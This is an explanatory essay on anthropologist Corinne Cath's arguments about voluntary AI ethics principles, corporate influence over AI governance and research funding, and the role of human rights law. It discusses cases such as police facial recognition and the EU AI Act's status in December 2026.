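# Corinne Cath on AI ethics principles and human rights in AI governance

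## Who is Corinne Cath, and where did the argument begin?

Corinne Cath, who has also published as Corinne Cath-Speth, is an anthropologist of technology. Since 2017 she has written, often with co-authors, about how societies should govern artificial intelligence (AI) and how far they should trust the ethical commitments that companies and governments write for themselves. She warns that voluntary ethics can serve the companies that shape it, and she calls for legal obligations, human rights standards and democratic accountability. She came to some of these views later. Her argument began with a milder paper, published with four colleagues in 2017, that compares three government reports.

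Most of Cath's career has been about the internet's infrastructure, with AI ethics as a side strand. She has degrees in anthropology and international relations from Utrecht University. Humanity in Action, an organisation that runs fellowships, lists her among its 2014 Lantos Congressional Fellows. Early in her career she advised on policy at the US House of Representatives and worked as a programme officer at ARTICLE 19, a non-profit that defends freedom of expression. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's profile *Corinne Cath-Speth*, she studied there for a master's degree in 2014–15 and for a doctorate from October 2016 to July 2021, on a studentship from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science. Her doctoral research was an ethnography of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. After working at Luminate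 Group, she joined the Open Technology Fund, an American grantmaker, in 2022 as Vice President of Research. She later became a postdoctoral researcher at TU Delft, where she studied how cloud computing affects public institutions. By the spring of 2026 she had returned to ARTICLE 19, whose *EU: Europe's cloud problem is not capacity, it's control* lists her as Interim Director of Global Team Digital.

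### Principles and duties

AI ethics principles are published statements of values for AI, such as fairness or transparency, and are not legally binding. Human rights law consists of treaties and national laws that oblige states to respect and protect listed rights. The two often use the same words, and the difference is noticeable mainly when something has gone wrong, because human rights law also obliges states to provide a remedy for breaches.

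A commitment is enforceable when an outsider can find that an organisation has broken it and make the organisation put things right. Suppose a bank's loan-scoring program turns down a woman who would have repaid, because it has learned to mark down people from her neighbourhood, where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. If the bank has published a principle of fairness, she can quote it in a complaint. The bank may look at her case again, or it may reply that the program is fair by the bank's own measure, and nobody outside the bank has the power to settle the matter. If the law forbids ethnic discrimination in lending, she can go to a court or a regulator, which can demand the bank's records, rule on whether the bank discriminated, and order it to pay her or decide again.

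The bank's reply in this example could be honest. AI Myths, a website about common misconceptions of AI, points out that researchers have proved some mathematical definitions of fairness incompatible, so two companies can both commit to fairness and build systems that conflict. Courts also disagree about what words mean, but they have procedures for reaching an answer that binds the parties.

Law does not guarantee the woman a remedy, though. Human rights treaties bind states, and her claim against a private bank usually depends on a national statute. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI takes effect once five parties have ratified it, including three members of the Council. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the treaty frames its obligations as principles for states to carry out in domestic law and lets them choose how to deal with the private sector.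 A state could therefore ratify it and still give her little to use against the bank. Most other international texts on AI are "soft law", meaning norms without legal force. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) classes standards, certification schemes and statements of principle as soft law, and notes that they have developed much faster than binding law.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, found 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them released after 2016. Companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for more than a third, while no African or South American country had one of its own on the list.

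Of the 84 documents, 73 mentioned transparency and 68 mentioned justice or fairness, but there was much less agreement on what those words required. Company documents used the terms "fairness" and "bias" far more often than "discrimination", the term the refused borrower's lawyer would need. Jobin and colleagues also found it unclear who was supposed to enforce ethical oversight.

The figure of 84 covers several kinds of document, including the Toronto Declaration, a human rights text by Access Now and Amnesty International, and two of the three government reports that Cath and her co-authors had compared in 2017. It therefore reflects a general rush to write guidance, and only partly a corporate fashion. That rush continued, with the research group AlgorithmWatch listing more than 160 guidelines and *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) citing a 2023 review of 200.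 But *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), drawing on a 2019 article by Brent Mittelstadt, reports little evidence that such documents have meaningfully changed how anyone designs AI.

### The 2017 comparison

Cath wrote the 2017 paper with Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, the philosopher whom she later opposed in print over Amsterdam's AI register. All five worked at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and Cath was in the first year of her doctorate. *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'* (Cath, Wachter and colleagues, 2017) compared reports from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs and the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. The abstract dates all three to October 2016, but the European text was a draft of 31 May 2016. The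 Parliament adopted a modified version in February 2017, while the paper was under review. The paper examined what each body thought a good society with AI would look like, whom it made responsible for getting there, and where its recommendations fell short.

The White House office proposed a small role for government. Agencies that already regulated cars and aircraft would fit AI into their existing rules, and the state would set outer limits, collect data and pay for the basic research that companies tend to neglect. Companies would continue to innovate within those limits. Cath and colleagues praised the public workshops behind the report and its detailed research plan, but found its treatment of fairness thin. The office expected transparency to solve many ethical problems, but the only methods it recommended were voluntary, industry-led standards and more research. It asked for unbiased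 data without saying who had the authority to declare a dataset unbiased, a question central to the case of the woman refused a loan.

The authors were also wary of self-regulation. They welcomed the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed body that had started in September 2016, as a sign that companies were taking ethical questions seriously. But they thought self-regulation was too limited to be the main strategy, because it would "tend to favour the goals of industry". This complaint takes up only a short passage in a long paper, but Cath developed it the following year in her introduction to a special issue of a Royal Society journal.

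The committee in Brussels proposed the most interventionist of the three plans, giving public bodies far more to do. It wanted a European agency for robotics and AI that would advise governments, monitor trends and keep an EU-wide register of smart robots. It asked the European Commission to clarify who is liable when a robot causes harm, and suggested compulsory insurance. Businesses would have to disclose how much they saved in social security contributions by automating. For designers and researchers, the committee proposed a non-binding charter with codes of conduct. Cath and her co-authors liked this mixture of hard and soft law. Their main objections were that the committee had left out AI without a physical body, such as a loan-scoring program, and had not named accountability or transparency among its guiding principles, though they acknowledged that its narrower focus on robots and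 civil liability might explain the gap.

The Commons committee thought it too soon for sector-wide regulation. It wanted the government to take the lead on digital skills, and it proposed a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute to draw up principles and encourage public debate. Its members would come from academia, industry, non-profits and the public. Cath and colleagues called this an excellent suggestion and disclosed in a footnote that they were affiliated with the institute. They objected that the committee offered no plan for carrying out its recommendations, never spelled out its free-market assumptions, and seemed to have visited only one AI company, DeepMind.

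All three reports emphasised ethical training for engineers or public education, and Cath and her co-authors worried that governments would use such measures to pass responsibility for ethical design to companies and citizens. They also found no account of how responsibility, cooperation and values were meant to fit together. Each body had listed problems and assigned tasks without saying what kind of society the tasks were meant to serve, whereas Cath and her co-authors wanted "a social strategy for AI, not mere tactics".

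### Why "unacceptable"?

Cath and colleagues thought that companies, sometimes together with academics, were already setting the standard for a good AI society by default, while governments were unwilling or unable to do so. They called this understandable, since corporate research was driving the technology and the private sector had led the discussion for a decade. They also called it unacceptable, because voters cannot remove a company's board or a university department, and neither has an obligation to plan for a fair sharing of the benefits over the long term. Governments have a democratic mandate to make rules for AI, and citizens can hold them to account.

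The argument does not depend on companies acting in bad faith, since even a firm with a thoughtful ethics team and good intentions would lack the mandate. That makes it harder to rebut than a charge of hypocrisy, and the authors apply it to academics too, including themselves. Its practical weakness is that, by the authors' own account, the accountable party was the one failing to act. They also doubted that the incoming Trump administration would carry the White House recommendations any further.

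Their proposal has two parts. One is an independent, international Council on AI and Data Ethics, with members from governments, companies, civil society and research. Governments would take the lead in organising the process that creates it, because of their mandate, but the council would then be independent of them, and everyone whom AI affects would contribute on an equal footing. The authors pointed to internet standards bodies as proof that such arrangements can work. (Cath's doctoral research was on one of these bodies.)

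This is hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind it. If companies should not define the good AI society because they answer to no electorate, it is not obvious why they should have an equal seat on a council that answers to no electorate either. The best reply is probably that the council would only advise. Its first job would be to describe the future that society wants from AI, and governments would keep the power to legislate. But then the proposal adds no means of enforcement. The council could have told the bank or its regulator what a fair lending system looks like, but not ordered anyone to reconsider the loan. In 2025, United Nations members created something similar, a Scientific Panel and a Global Dialogue on AI, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also classes as soft law.

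The other part is a guiding idea, human dignity. Cath and colleagues knew the standard objection that dignity is an empty concept into which people read whatever they like, and they conceded that it does not mean the same thing to everyone. They responded by tying the word to its use in legal texts: the preamble and Article 1 of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and, by implication, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. They argued that this basis made the concept established enough in law, politics and ethics to guide the planning.

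The answer partly works. It shows that dignity has a settled place in law, which "a positive impact on society" does not, but it does not show that these texts specify what dignity demands in a given case. Their legal force also varies a good deal. The Universal Declaration is not a treaty. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. The GDPR binds companies directly, but the authors found dignity only implicit in it. The paper hints at how dignity might apply to the loan. One of the harms it lists is AI that profiles people into "inescapable and generic categories", and a woman whom a bank turns down because of her postcode could fairly describe her treatment that way.

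Few people drafting principles took up the suggestion. Dignity appeared in 13 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues collected two years later, and none defined it, apart from a remark in one that it belongs to humans, not robots.

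## Why does Cath think voluntary AI ethics can serve industry?

Cath edited the Royal Society theme issue with Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi. When she wrote her introduction, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2018), at least a dozen countries had put forward AI strategies over six months, and Google had published its own AI principles. Cath called the industry's efforts "laudable" and then asked who sets the agenda for governing AI, what cultural logic that agenda carries, and who benefits from it.

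Cath's argument applies even to a company that keeps its promises, because such a company still gains a good deal if it also decides which promises count as AI ethics. Critics of corporate ethics often make the simpler charge of ethics washing, which is that companies talk about ethics to look responsible, or to avoid regulation, without changing what they do. Cath's introduction does not use the term.

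### How the debate narrows

Cath argued that a handful of American companies set the agenda and that their position rested on data. In her view, writing AI software did not necessarily take massive resources, so much of the value lay in the data a company held. Google, Facebook and Amazon could gather large amounts of it. In a footnote, she acknowledged the big Chinese firms but thought them less prominent in global AI policy.

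Cath uses "cultural logic" to mean the way people picture AI, which affects the rules they think possible. She worries that an American corporate agenda will suit other places badly; the EU, for instance, has very different privacy law. She also worries about the picture of AI as a black box, too complicated for outsiders to understand. Officials who believe this will want AI developers involved when they write the rules. Cath drew on Joshua Kroll, a contributor to the issue, who argued that algorithms are fundamentally understandable and that using an inadequate one is malpractice by whoever controls it. On that view, a bank that cannot explain why its program refused a loan should not have used the program. Kroll's claim about understanding is harder to defend now than in 2018, because developers of today's large language models cannot fully explain their own systems' outputs. His claim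 about malpractice still holds, because the bank can choose not to use such a model.

Cath pointed out that the companies advising governments on AI were mostly the ones that led online marketing and data collection. They use their data to build new AI services, the services strengthen their hold on the market, and their standing in AI then justifies giving them a role in rule-making. In that role, they have little reason to bring up the marketing and data collection that fund their other work. Suppose a regulator asks whether a social media company shows job advertisements equally to men and women. The company can measure this, publish the result and correct the program without anyone asking whether it should be tracking people across the internet to sell the advertisements. Cath thought that voluntary frameworks and narrow technical readings of fairness, accountability and transparency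 in the same way left out binding regulation and what she called "the internet's business model of advertising and attention".

Cath had two main pieces of evidence that companies were already shaping the rules. First, the European Commission had just appointed a High-Level Expert Group to help carry out its AI strategy. By her count, almost half of its 52 members came from industry, 17 from academia and only four from civil society, though she could not establish every affiliation. Second, when Facebook's chief executive testified to two US Senate committees about the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, several senators asked him how they should regulate his company.

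Both examples show access but not influence. Senators can ask a witness what the law should be and then ignore the answer. The EU had a large group of industry advisers and still passed a binding law, the AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and requires checks on others. The advisers may have softened the law, but we can't tell from a list of members. Cath comes closest to proving influence in a footnote, which cites a newspaper report that members of the European Parliament had copied lobbyists' demands into law.

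Her conclusions are moderate. She asked readers not to take the argument as dismissing industry's work or existing ethical and technical solutions, and she accepted that law, ethics and technology can complement one another. She wanted fairer representation for the people AI affects and more initiatives from outside the United States. She credited the call for human rights principles to three contributors to the issue, Paul Nemitz, Vidushi Marda and Floridi.

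Who sets the agenda is still an open question. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) raises it about the constitution Anthropic wrote to govern the behaviour of its AI model, Claude, and argues that no democratic body has the authority to determine such principles. Anthropic had already experimented with drafting them with public input. The article takes the experiment as proof that the method works and criticises the company for not applying it to its product.

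### From data to infrastructure

Cath's explanation of the companies' lead is out of date, because data alone no longer accounts for that lead now that training a leading AI model takes enormous computing power. But this change has hardly weakened the largest companies. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025) argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the best placed to profit from AI, because it increases demand for the cloud processing power and storage they rent out.

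Cath had moved in the same direction. In her 2023 essay *Eaten by the Internet*, about the book of the same name that she edited, she urged readers to look past data collection to the chips, cloud services, operating systems and browsers on which other companies depend. Few firms supply these, and she argued that this lets them shape societies to their liking. The essay doesn't discuss ethics statements, but if a company's power comes from owning this infrastructure, publishing principles does not reduce it.

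In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's cloud division took Signal, Lloyds Bank and several British government services offline. In *Amazon Cloud Outage Reveals Democratic Deficit in Relying on Big Tech*, Cath and Don Le, a colleague at ARTICLE 19, called such disruptions "democratic failures" because journalism, private messaging and public services depended on a few companies with little accountability (Cath and Le, 2025). They discussed requiring institutions to map their reliance on cloud providers, and requiring public bodies to spread that reliance across more providers. They doubted that regulation and market measures would be enough, and wanted communities to build different infrastructure altogether.

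The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group on internet policy, argued in a scathing reply that an outage does not target anyone's opinions or change anyone's political rights, any more than a missed newspaper delivery does. The group counted at least a dozen cloud providers worldwide and pointed out that Amazon loses money and customers when its service fails. It accused Cath and Le of using free speech as cover for an anti-capitalist programme.

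The reply is right about free speech in the strict sense, and a public cooperative's servers can fail too. Its point about the dozen providers is less convincing, because a customer may still find it slow and expensive to leave the one that runs its systems. Neither side gives figures on market share or the cost of switching, which would be more useful to a reader than the argument over the word "democratic". The group concedes that concentration can increase systemic risk. It disagrees with Cath mainly about whether customers have enough control if they can switch providers, or whether the public also needs a say.

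### Money without instructions

Cath suspects that university research on AI ethics can also serve industry. In "Your Thoughts for a Penny?", she and doctoral student Os Keyes argue that a company does not need to dictate research results if it can choose the researchers. The chapter appeared in Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues' *Economies of Virtue* (2022), a collection about the money behind AI ethics.

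During her doctorate, Cath worked with senior academics on projects for large social media companies, on topics such as AI content moderation. She took part willingly, since an anthropologist of technology rarely gets to see how such companies make decisions. When she suggested that the research address the companies' business model, which depends on collecting data about users, her senior colleagues objected. She asked whether the terms of the grant forbade it. They answered that the money came with "no strings attached", but that they would not tell a company to change its business model because the company would never give up its "golden goose".

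Cath thinks the companies made the important decision before the work began, when they invited academics who wanted to improve the industry and were unlikely to challenge it. This selection has effects beyond any single project. Grants make some questions look reasonable and others extreme, and junior researchers learn the difference from their supervisors. The companies can also cite the research as a sign that they listen to critics. Cath acknowledges that some academics with industry money do make hard structural criticisms.

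Keyes is one of them. In 2019 Microsoft awarded Keyes a fellowship that covered three years of tuition and salary and required only continued enrolment and research of Keyes's choosing. Keyes then testified to the Washington state legislature in favour of regulating facial recognition, and Microsoft took the other side. The company argued, among other things, that it could be trusted to address the technology's biases itself with help from experts from marginalised communities. Keyes was such an expert, but Microsoft's lawyer had no idea who Keyes was. The research division that paid for the fellowship may well have disagreed with the lawyer. But Keyes concluded that a company can benefit from paying someone who wants to abolish one of its products, because the payment lets it claim to be solving the problem in-house.

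The fellowship also gave Keyes priority for internships at Microsoft. Keyes met valued collaborators through such opportunities, including Cath, and had less time for the communities whose concerns had prompted the research.

Cath's and Keyes's stories show how industry influence could work without a contract clause or a threat, and Cath's explains why an inspection of grant agreements would miss it. They cannot show how common such influence is, although the chapter presents them as demonstrating its "pervasiveness". Both are composites of several experiences, and Cath's names no projects or companies, so nobody can check them or hear the senior colleagues' version. Those colleagues may simply have thought it pointless to include advice that a company was certain to reject. Keyes's testimony also counts against a strong version of the thesis, since Microsoft's money did not stop a public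 attack on Microsoft's position.

Better evidence would compare what academics study before and after they take company money, and compare them with similar academics who never took any. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) instead measures the influence of companies' own research. Between 2020 and March 2025, five leading AI companies published 1,527 papers on generative AI and six leading American universities published 3,578, yet the company papers received more citations, about 120,000 compared with 79,000. These figures do not show whether company grants change what university researchers write about ethics.

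Funders other than companies also influence which research gets done. The editors of *Economies of Virtue* started the project with a grant of 9,000 Australian dollars from a largely publicly funded academy, and they admit they had noticed that AI ethics was "eminently fundable". They also report that politicians can interfere with grants in Australia. This complicates one of Cath and Keyes's remedies, which is for governments to pay for research on questions that companies avoid. Still, a researcher who can approach several kinds of funder is better off than one who can approach only one kind.

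### Two kinds of criticism

Cath and Keyes sort research on AI ethics by how deep its criticism goes. In internal critique, researchers work within existing forms of governance and try to improve them. In immanent critique, a term taken from the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi, they question the premises and economic interests behind a practice and aim to transform it. An internal critic of facial recognition might ask for equal error rates across skin colours, while an immanent critic might ask why anyone should build the system and who makes money from it. Cath and Keyes argue that companies prefer to fund internal critics.

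Internal critique includes codes of ethics, work on algorithmic fairness, and even some attempts at binding regulation, if they are based on the assumption that AI will spread. A law that sets accuracy standards for police cameras, for example, is based on the assumption that the cameras are inevitable. In 2017, Cath and her co-authors looked to democratic governments to supply what companies could not. By 2022, she no longer assumed that a rule challenges the industry just because it is binding.

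The distinction helps readers notice what a proposal leaves out, but it is a poor guide to what would help. Equal error rates might spare somebody a wrongful arrest next year, while the industry may never be transformed. A critic could also use the label to dismiss almost any reform a legislature might pass. Cath avoids this in her own part of the chapter. She accepts that internal critique has "a clear place in academia" and objects to how company money favours it.

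Cath and Keyes consider how researchers should respond when a company offers a grant. Refusing outright is morally clear, but it is easier for a professor with a salary than for a student without one. Researchers could also take the money and write whatever they like, but that works only once or twice before funders compare notes and their students are distrusted too. Cath and Keyes settle on "feminist refusal", an idea from the political theorist Bonnie Honig. In this approach, researchers treat both accepting and refusing as tactics, decide with peers while considering people who have less power, and revisit the decision as its effects become clear. For example, they might join a company's project on the understanding that the published analysis will cover the changes the company refused to consider.

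That example is concrete, and a company's response to it would be informative. The general advice is much looser. It includes no condition under which a researcher must decline, so someone who has already decided to take the money could probably call that tactical. Cath and Keyes do ask tenured academics to be open about their dealings with industry, and the chapter includes a disclosure that Microsoft was funding Keyes and that Cath's contribution was unfunded.

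### Does misuse discredit ethics?

Elettra Bietti's *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) warned that critics of ethics washing were engaging in "ethics bashing", her term for wrongly treating moral philosophy as the same thing as a company's ethics board or public relations. She also objected to the ideas that philosophy competes with political organising and that it is too remote from practice to matter. She defended ethics as a form of inquiry that can question any arrangement, including self-regulation. This point is hard to deny, because the charge of ethics washing is itself a moral judgement. But it does little to weaken Cath's argument, which was about who controls the discussion, and Cath wrote in 2018 that ethics and law could work together.

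Van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, accepts Bietti's distinction but argues that companies find ethics easy to use partly because one style of ethics produces lists of general principles. A company can put a philosopher's list on its website without anyone having studied what the company does. Van Maanen would start from particular cases and their politics, and thinks that academics who write such lists share responsibility for their misuse. He is cautious about Cath and Keyes's subject, remarking that the effect of funding on research is always hard to prove.

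In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (2026), Edward Harcourt, interim director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, also rejects ethics washing, but he objects to the assumption that ethics must always oppose AI. He argues that people who condemn the technology flatter themselves, since its faults reflect human habits, including those of consumers. This is a fair warning against treating the public as innocent. But blaming human habits in general groups a person who chats to a bot with the company that designed it to keep them chatting, and Cath's work is about the difference in power between the two.

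An outsider still cannot tell from this whether a particular company means what it says. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, offer a way to find out. They define ethics washing by behaviour, as signalling a commitment to ethics without acting sufficiently in line with it, because outsiders cannot observe intentions. Their main example is the advisory council that Google announced in March 2019 and dissolved nine days later, after criticism of its membership. The members were unpaid outsiders who would have met four times a year, and Google's developers could have ignored their advice.

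Biddle and colleagues argue that an ethics office is more than a symbol if it has power, which it does if the company would struggle without it. They take three conditions for this from organisation theory: the office must help the company cope with uncertainty, its job must be hard for anyone else to do, and its work must be so connected to other departments' work that stopping it would soon disrupt the main business. A journalist looking into the bank's loan program could ask whether new products need the ethics office's approval, whether the office has ever refused one, and whether employees may criticise the bank in public. A company that advertises its ethics office owes good-faith answers to such questions. If it gives none, outsiders have a reason to suspect ethics washing, though the company might still be serious about ethics.

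Biddle and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful office can also fail because it is too small, managers bypass it when a deadline is close, or wrongdoers inside the company have taken it over. Another limit of the test matters more for Cath's argument, because the test compares a company's conduct with its announced values but does not judge those values. A social media company whose ethics office blocks discriminatory advertisements could pass, even if nobody there is allowed to question the data collection behind the advertising.

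The paper also considers what would give an ethics office power. Consumers and campaigners might pressure the company, or investors and valuable employees might threaten to leave. Biddle and colleagues think both kinds of pressure are hard to keep up, since the public can rarely see what a company is doing and its leaders have financial reasons to cut corners. Governments can demand information and impose penalties, and a company facing them needs people who can keep it within the rules. Regulators have weaknesses too, especially where politicians rely on technology firms for campaign money, but a voluntary ethics office may get much of its power from law.

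## What would human rights law add to ethics principles?

Cath took up this question in 2020, in a 90-minute tutorial at FAT*, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. She presented it with Mark Latonero, who led human rights research at the institute Data & Society; Vidushi Marda, a legal researcher at ARTICLE 19; and Roya Pakzad, the founder of the human rights and technology group Taraaz. In their outline, they respond to calls to move "beyond voluntary ethics frameworks" towards approaches based in law, with "concrete obligations for industry". But they also describe human rights as "complementary" to FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics), the research field of the conference.

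FATE researchers develop methods such as measuring whether a program makes more mistakes about one group of people than another. The presenters accepted these methods but objected to leaving companies free to decide whether to use them and what to do about the results. A law against discrimination limits that freedom, but a judge applying it still needs someone to measure the error rates, so human rights law and FATE research can complement each other. The presenters probably also chose the word "complementary" to be tactful, given their audience. They recommended human rights impact assessments, which are structured checks of whose rights a system may affect, how, and what to do about it, and thought these could strengthen the checks that engineers already carry out.

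### Police cameras at a protest

In the tutorial's example, researchers at a technology company build a facial recognition service, and a police force becomes a client. The presenters mention the Hong Kong protests, where facial recognition affected several rights at once. They list privacy, non-discrimination, freedom of expression, and freedom of assembly and association, citing the article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that protects each one. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding treaty, also protects all of these rights.

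Suppose the police scan 20,000 faces at a march and compare them with a watchlist. The software wrongly matches one innocent person in every thousand, whatever their ethnic group, so officers stop about 20 people by mistake. An engineer who tests only for equal error rates would pass this system. If the company then eliminated the errors, nobody would be stopped by mistake, but the police could also identify everyone who came by searching a large enough database. The improved accuracy would give someone who fears losing their job over the march more reason to stay at home.

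Equal error rates can also hide unequal treatment. If the police scan 100,000 faces in one neighbourhood and 10,000 in another, software that wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 faces will produce about 100 wrongful matches in the first and 10 in the second. This criticism applies only to a narrow fairness test, since many FATE researchers do study where and why people use a system.

Human rights law also protects people's right to march. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, for example, a government may restrict privacy, expression or assembly only if the law allows it, the aim is legitimate, and the restriction is necessary and proportionate. The police therefore have to justify using the cameras, however accurate they are. Searching a crowd for a man who has threatened to bomb it would be easier to justify than recording who attended.

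The company did not operate the cameras, but it still has responsibilities under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard from 2011. *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance* (Su, 2022) quotes the relevant passage, which says that companies should try to prevent or reduce the harm that customers and other business partners do with their products, even if the companies did not contribute to it. An impact assessment would therefore need to begin before the sale and cover the client's record, the laws that restrain it and the events where it plans to use the cameras. An engineer could test the same software for fairness without knowing who the client was. After the assessment, the company could write limits into the contract, keep the power to cut off access, or refuse to sell.

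The outline mentions "avenues for recourse and redress" but names none. A British case later in 2020 suggests what they might be. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police over cameras that had scanned crowds in a Cardiff shopping street and at a protest. He was not on a watchlist and had not been arrested, so error rates had little to do with his complaint. The Court of Appeal found that the police had violated his right to privacy, mainly because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. It also found that the force had breached its legal duty to promote equality, because it had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The second finding illustrates what the presenters meant by "complementary", since the law created a duty that a police force would use FATE methods to meet.

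Bridges won, but as Su notes, the ruling did not stop all police use of the technology. A force with clearer rules and a proper bias check could start using it again.

### Where does the obligation come from?

Human rights treaties bind police forces, which are part of the state, but they do not usually bind the company directly. The Guiding Principles are not enforceable, although many companies have adopted the assessments they recommend. When Su wrote, negotiators were still working on a treaty that would make multinational companies liable for abuses. For now, only national or EU law can impose enforceable obligations on the company.

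The successes in Su's article fit this pattern. A court stopped Arkansas from using an algorithm that had drastically cut care for severely disabled people. In 2021, Canadian regulators ruled under federal and provincial privacy statutes that Clearview AI, an American company that had collected people's photographs for facial recognition, had conducted mass surveillance. Clearview argued that it had no connection to Canada, but the regulators answered that it had gathered Canadians' images and marketed its service to Canadian police. By contrast, Su sees no clear legal remedy against SenseNets, a Chinese company involved in the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, beyond mobilising public opinion.

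Su's best argument is that human rights would add more settled meanings, even if national law has to enforce them. A company can choose among at least 21 definitions of fairness, whereas decades of argument between courts and campaigners have left fewer readings of equality and non-discrimination open and given some of them authority. Su also hopes that a common standard would reduce regulatory arbitrage, in which companies move to wherever the rules are loosest. That seems less convincing, because companies would have little reason to stay put if countries could ignore the standard.

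Su favors "a domestic legal regime" informed by human rights law over a system that relies on corporate ethics. This position is narrower and much easier to defend than the claim that human rights are enforceable and ethics is not.

### Can rights settle a conflict between rights?

The philosopher Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, objected to replacing ethics with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Canca's example is AI that diagnoses disease, which could serve the right to life but threatens the right to privacy because its developers need patients' data. If engineers can protect the data fully, the two rights don't conflict, and a utilitarian, a Kantian and a human rights lawyer would all recommend the same solution. If they can't, somebody has to decide how much privacy to give up to help people who are ill now. Canca thinks the Declaration leads to "a dead end" here,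 while ethical theories at least offer principles for the trade-off. For example, a utilitarian would look for the least overall harm, and a theorist of social justice would ask which parts of society bear the harm.

This is right about the Declaration as a list. Article 29 allows limits on rights for the sake of other people's rights and the general welfare, but gives little guidance on where to draw them. However, human rights law includes more than the Declaration. Judges regularly weigh competing interests by asking whether a limit on a right is necessary and proportionate, and they explain their reasons in public. Canca anticipates part of this reply and answers that binding national laws bring in interpretations that are not universal. They do, but the ethical theories are not universal either. A utilitarian and a Kantian may disagree about the patients' data, and neither has the authority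 to bind the hospital.

Canca is also right that law cannot replace ethics, because proportionality requires moral judgement. The tutorial did not propose replacing ethics with law, and Canca thinks the Declaration is a good tool for spotting what might be wrong with an AI system.

### Ineffective, individual, easy to adopt

Su supports a role for human rights law but gives three reasons to expect less of it, one of which is weak enforcement. Outside regional systems such as Europe's, international bodies can do little more than shame a government, and suing at home doesn't help where the courts are not independent. But a company's ethics code offers even less protection in such places, so weak enforcement is a reason not to rely on international law alone, rather than a reason to prefer voluntary principles.

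Su also worries that human rights cases miss structural harm because they are about individuals. The Bridges judgment supports this more than Su's short discussion suggests. The Court of Appeal accepted that the police cameras were a proportionate interference with Bridges's privacy, since the effect on him was negligible. It added that a negligible effect does not carry more weight because many other people experienced it too. A campaigner worried about surveillance would say that the effect on the whole crowd was what mattered. Su adds that a privacy claim against the police does not address the wider surveillance economy that makes facial recognition so common. In 2022, Cath similarly doubted that a rule challenges the industry merely because it is binding.

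Su replies that courts can take a wider view, and that the European Court of Human Rights has sometimes required states to change their institutions. The Clearview ruling also concerned a company's whole practice of collecting images of people's faces. These examples show that the law can deal with more than harm to one person, but none of them addresses whether a company should be able to base its business on surveillance.

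The remaining problem is that the organisations human rights are supposed to restrain can co-opt the language and procedures of human rights for their own use. The language is easy to adopt. China's first national statement on AI ethics, for example, includes respect for human rights. Companies can also co-opt the procedures. After UN investigators concluded that Facebook had played a "determining role" in stirring up hatred against the Rohingya in Myanmar, the company commissioned a human rights impact assessment. According to Su, the assessment cleared Facebook of causing or contributing to harm. Cath's co-presenter Latonero and Aaina Agarwal later found that it had not adequately examined the most important effects of Facebook's products in the country.

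Su's other example is a mine in Eritrea owned by the Canadian company Nevsun. An auditor reported in 2015 that the risk of child labour there was remote. Five years later, Canada's Supreme Court allowed Eritrean workers who alleged torture to sue Nevsun in Canada. The case suggests that a reassuring answer to one question can leave out a lot. It does not prove the auditor wrong, because the allegations were not about child labour and the court had not decided whether they were true.

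This objection should trouble Cath more than the others, because it closely resembles her own account of corporate ethics. A company that commissions and publishes its own assessment can choose the assessor and the question. It can also use the paperwork to defend itself against people its system has harmed. Latonero and Agarwal still thought assessments were worth having if they covered social as well as technical factors. An assessment would be harder to co-opt if the law required it, affected people took part in it, and someone outside the company could reject it. The tutorial's outline does not set these conditions. Su also points out that people debating assessments tend to skip the question of whether anyone should build the system at all.

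### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act applies to companies as well as public authorities. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices, eight of which have been illegal since February 2025. These eight include live facial recognition by police in public places and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases. The ninth ban, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, began to apply this month.

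The ban on live recognition by police has exceptions, including searches for missing people and for suspects in certain serious crimes. While lawmakers were negotiating the Act, ARTICLE 19 joined a coalition letter against legalising "dangerous and discriminatory police AI". The ban also covers only real-time identification. If officers film a demonstration and run recognition software on the footage a week later, they are using a high-risk system, which the Act allows under certain conditions.

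Those conditions do not apply yet because the EU's lawmakers postponed them in June 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for uses such as facial recognition and credit scoring will start on 2 December 2027. Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, will follow in August 2028. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. The Commission asked two European standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025, but they missed that deadline and the next, and by October 2026 they had published one standard.

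In its press release *AI Act* (2026), the European Parliament described the changes as simplification that keeps the law's main provisions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, wanted the changes to go much further, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". But the delay of 16 months from the original date has a real effect on anyone whom such a system misjudges in the meantime.

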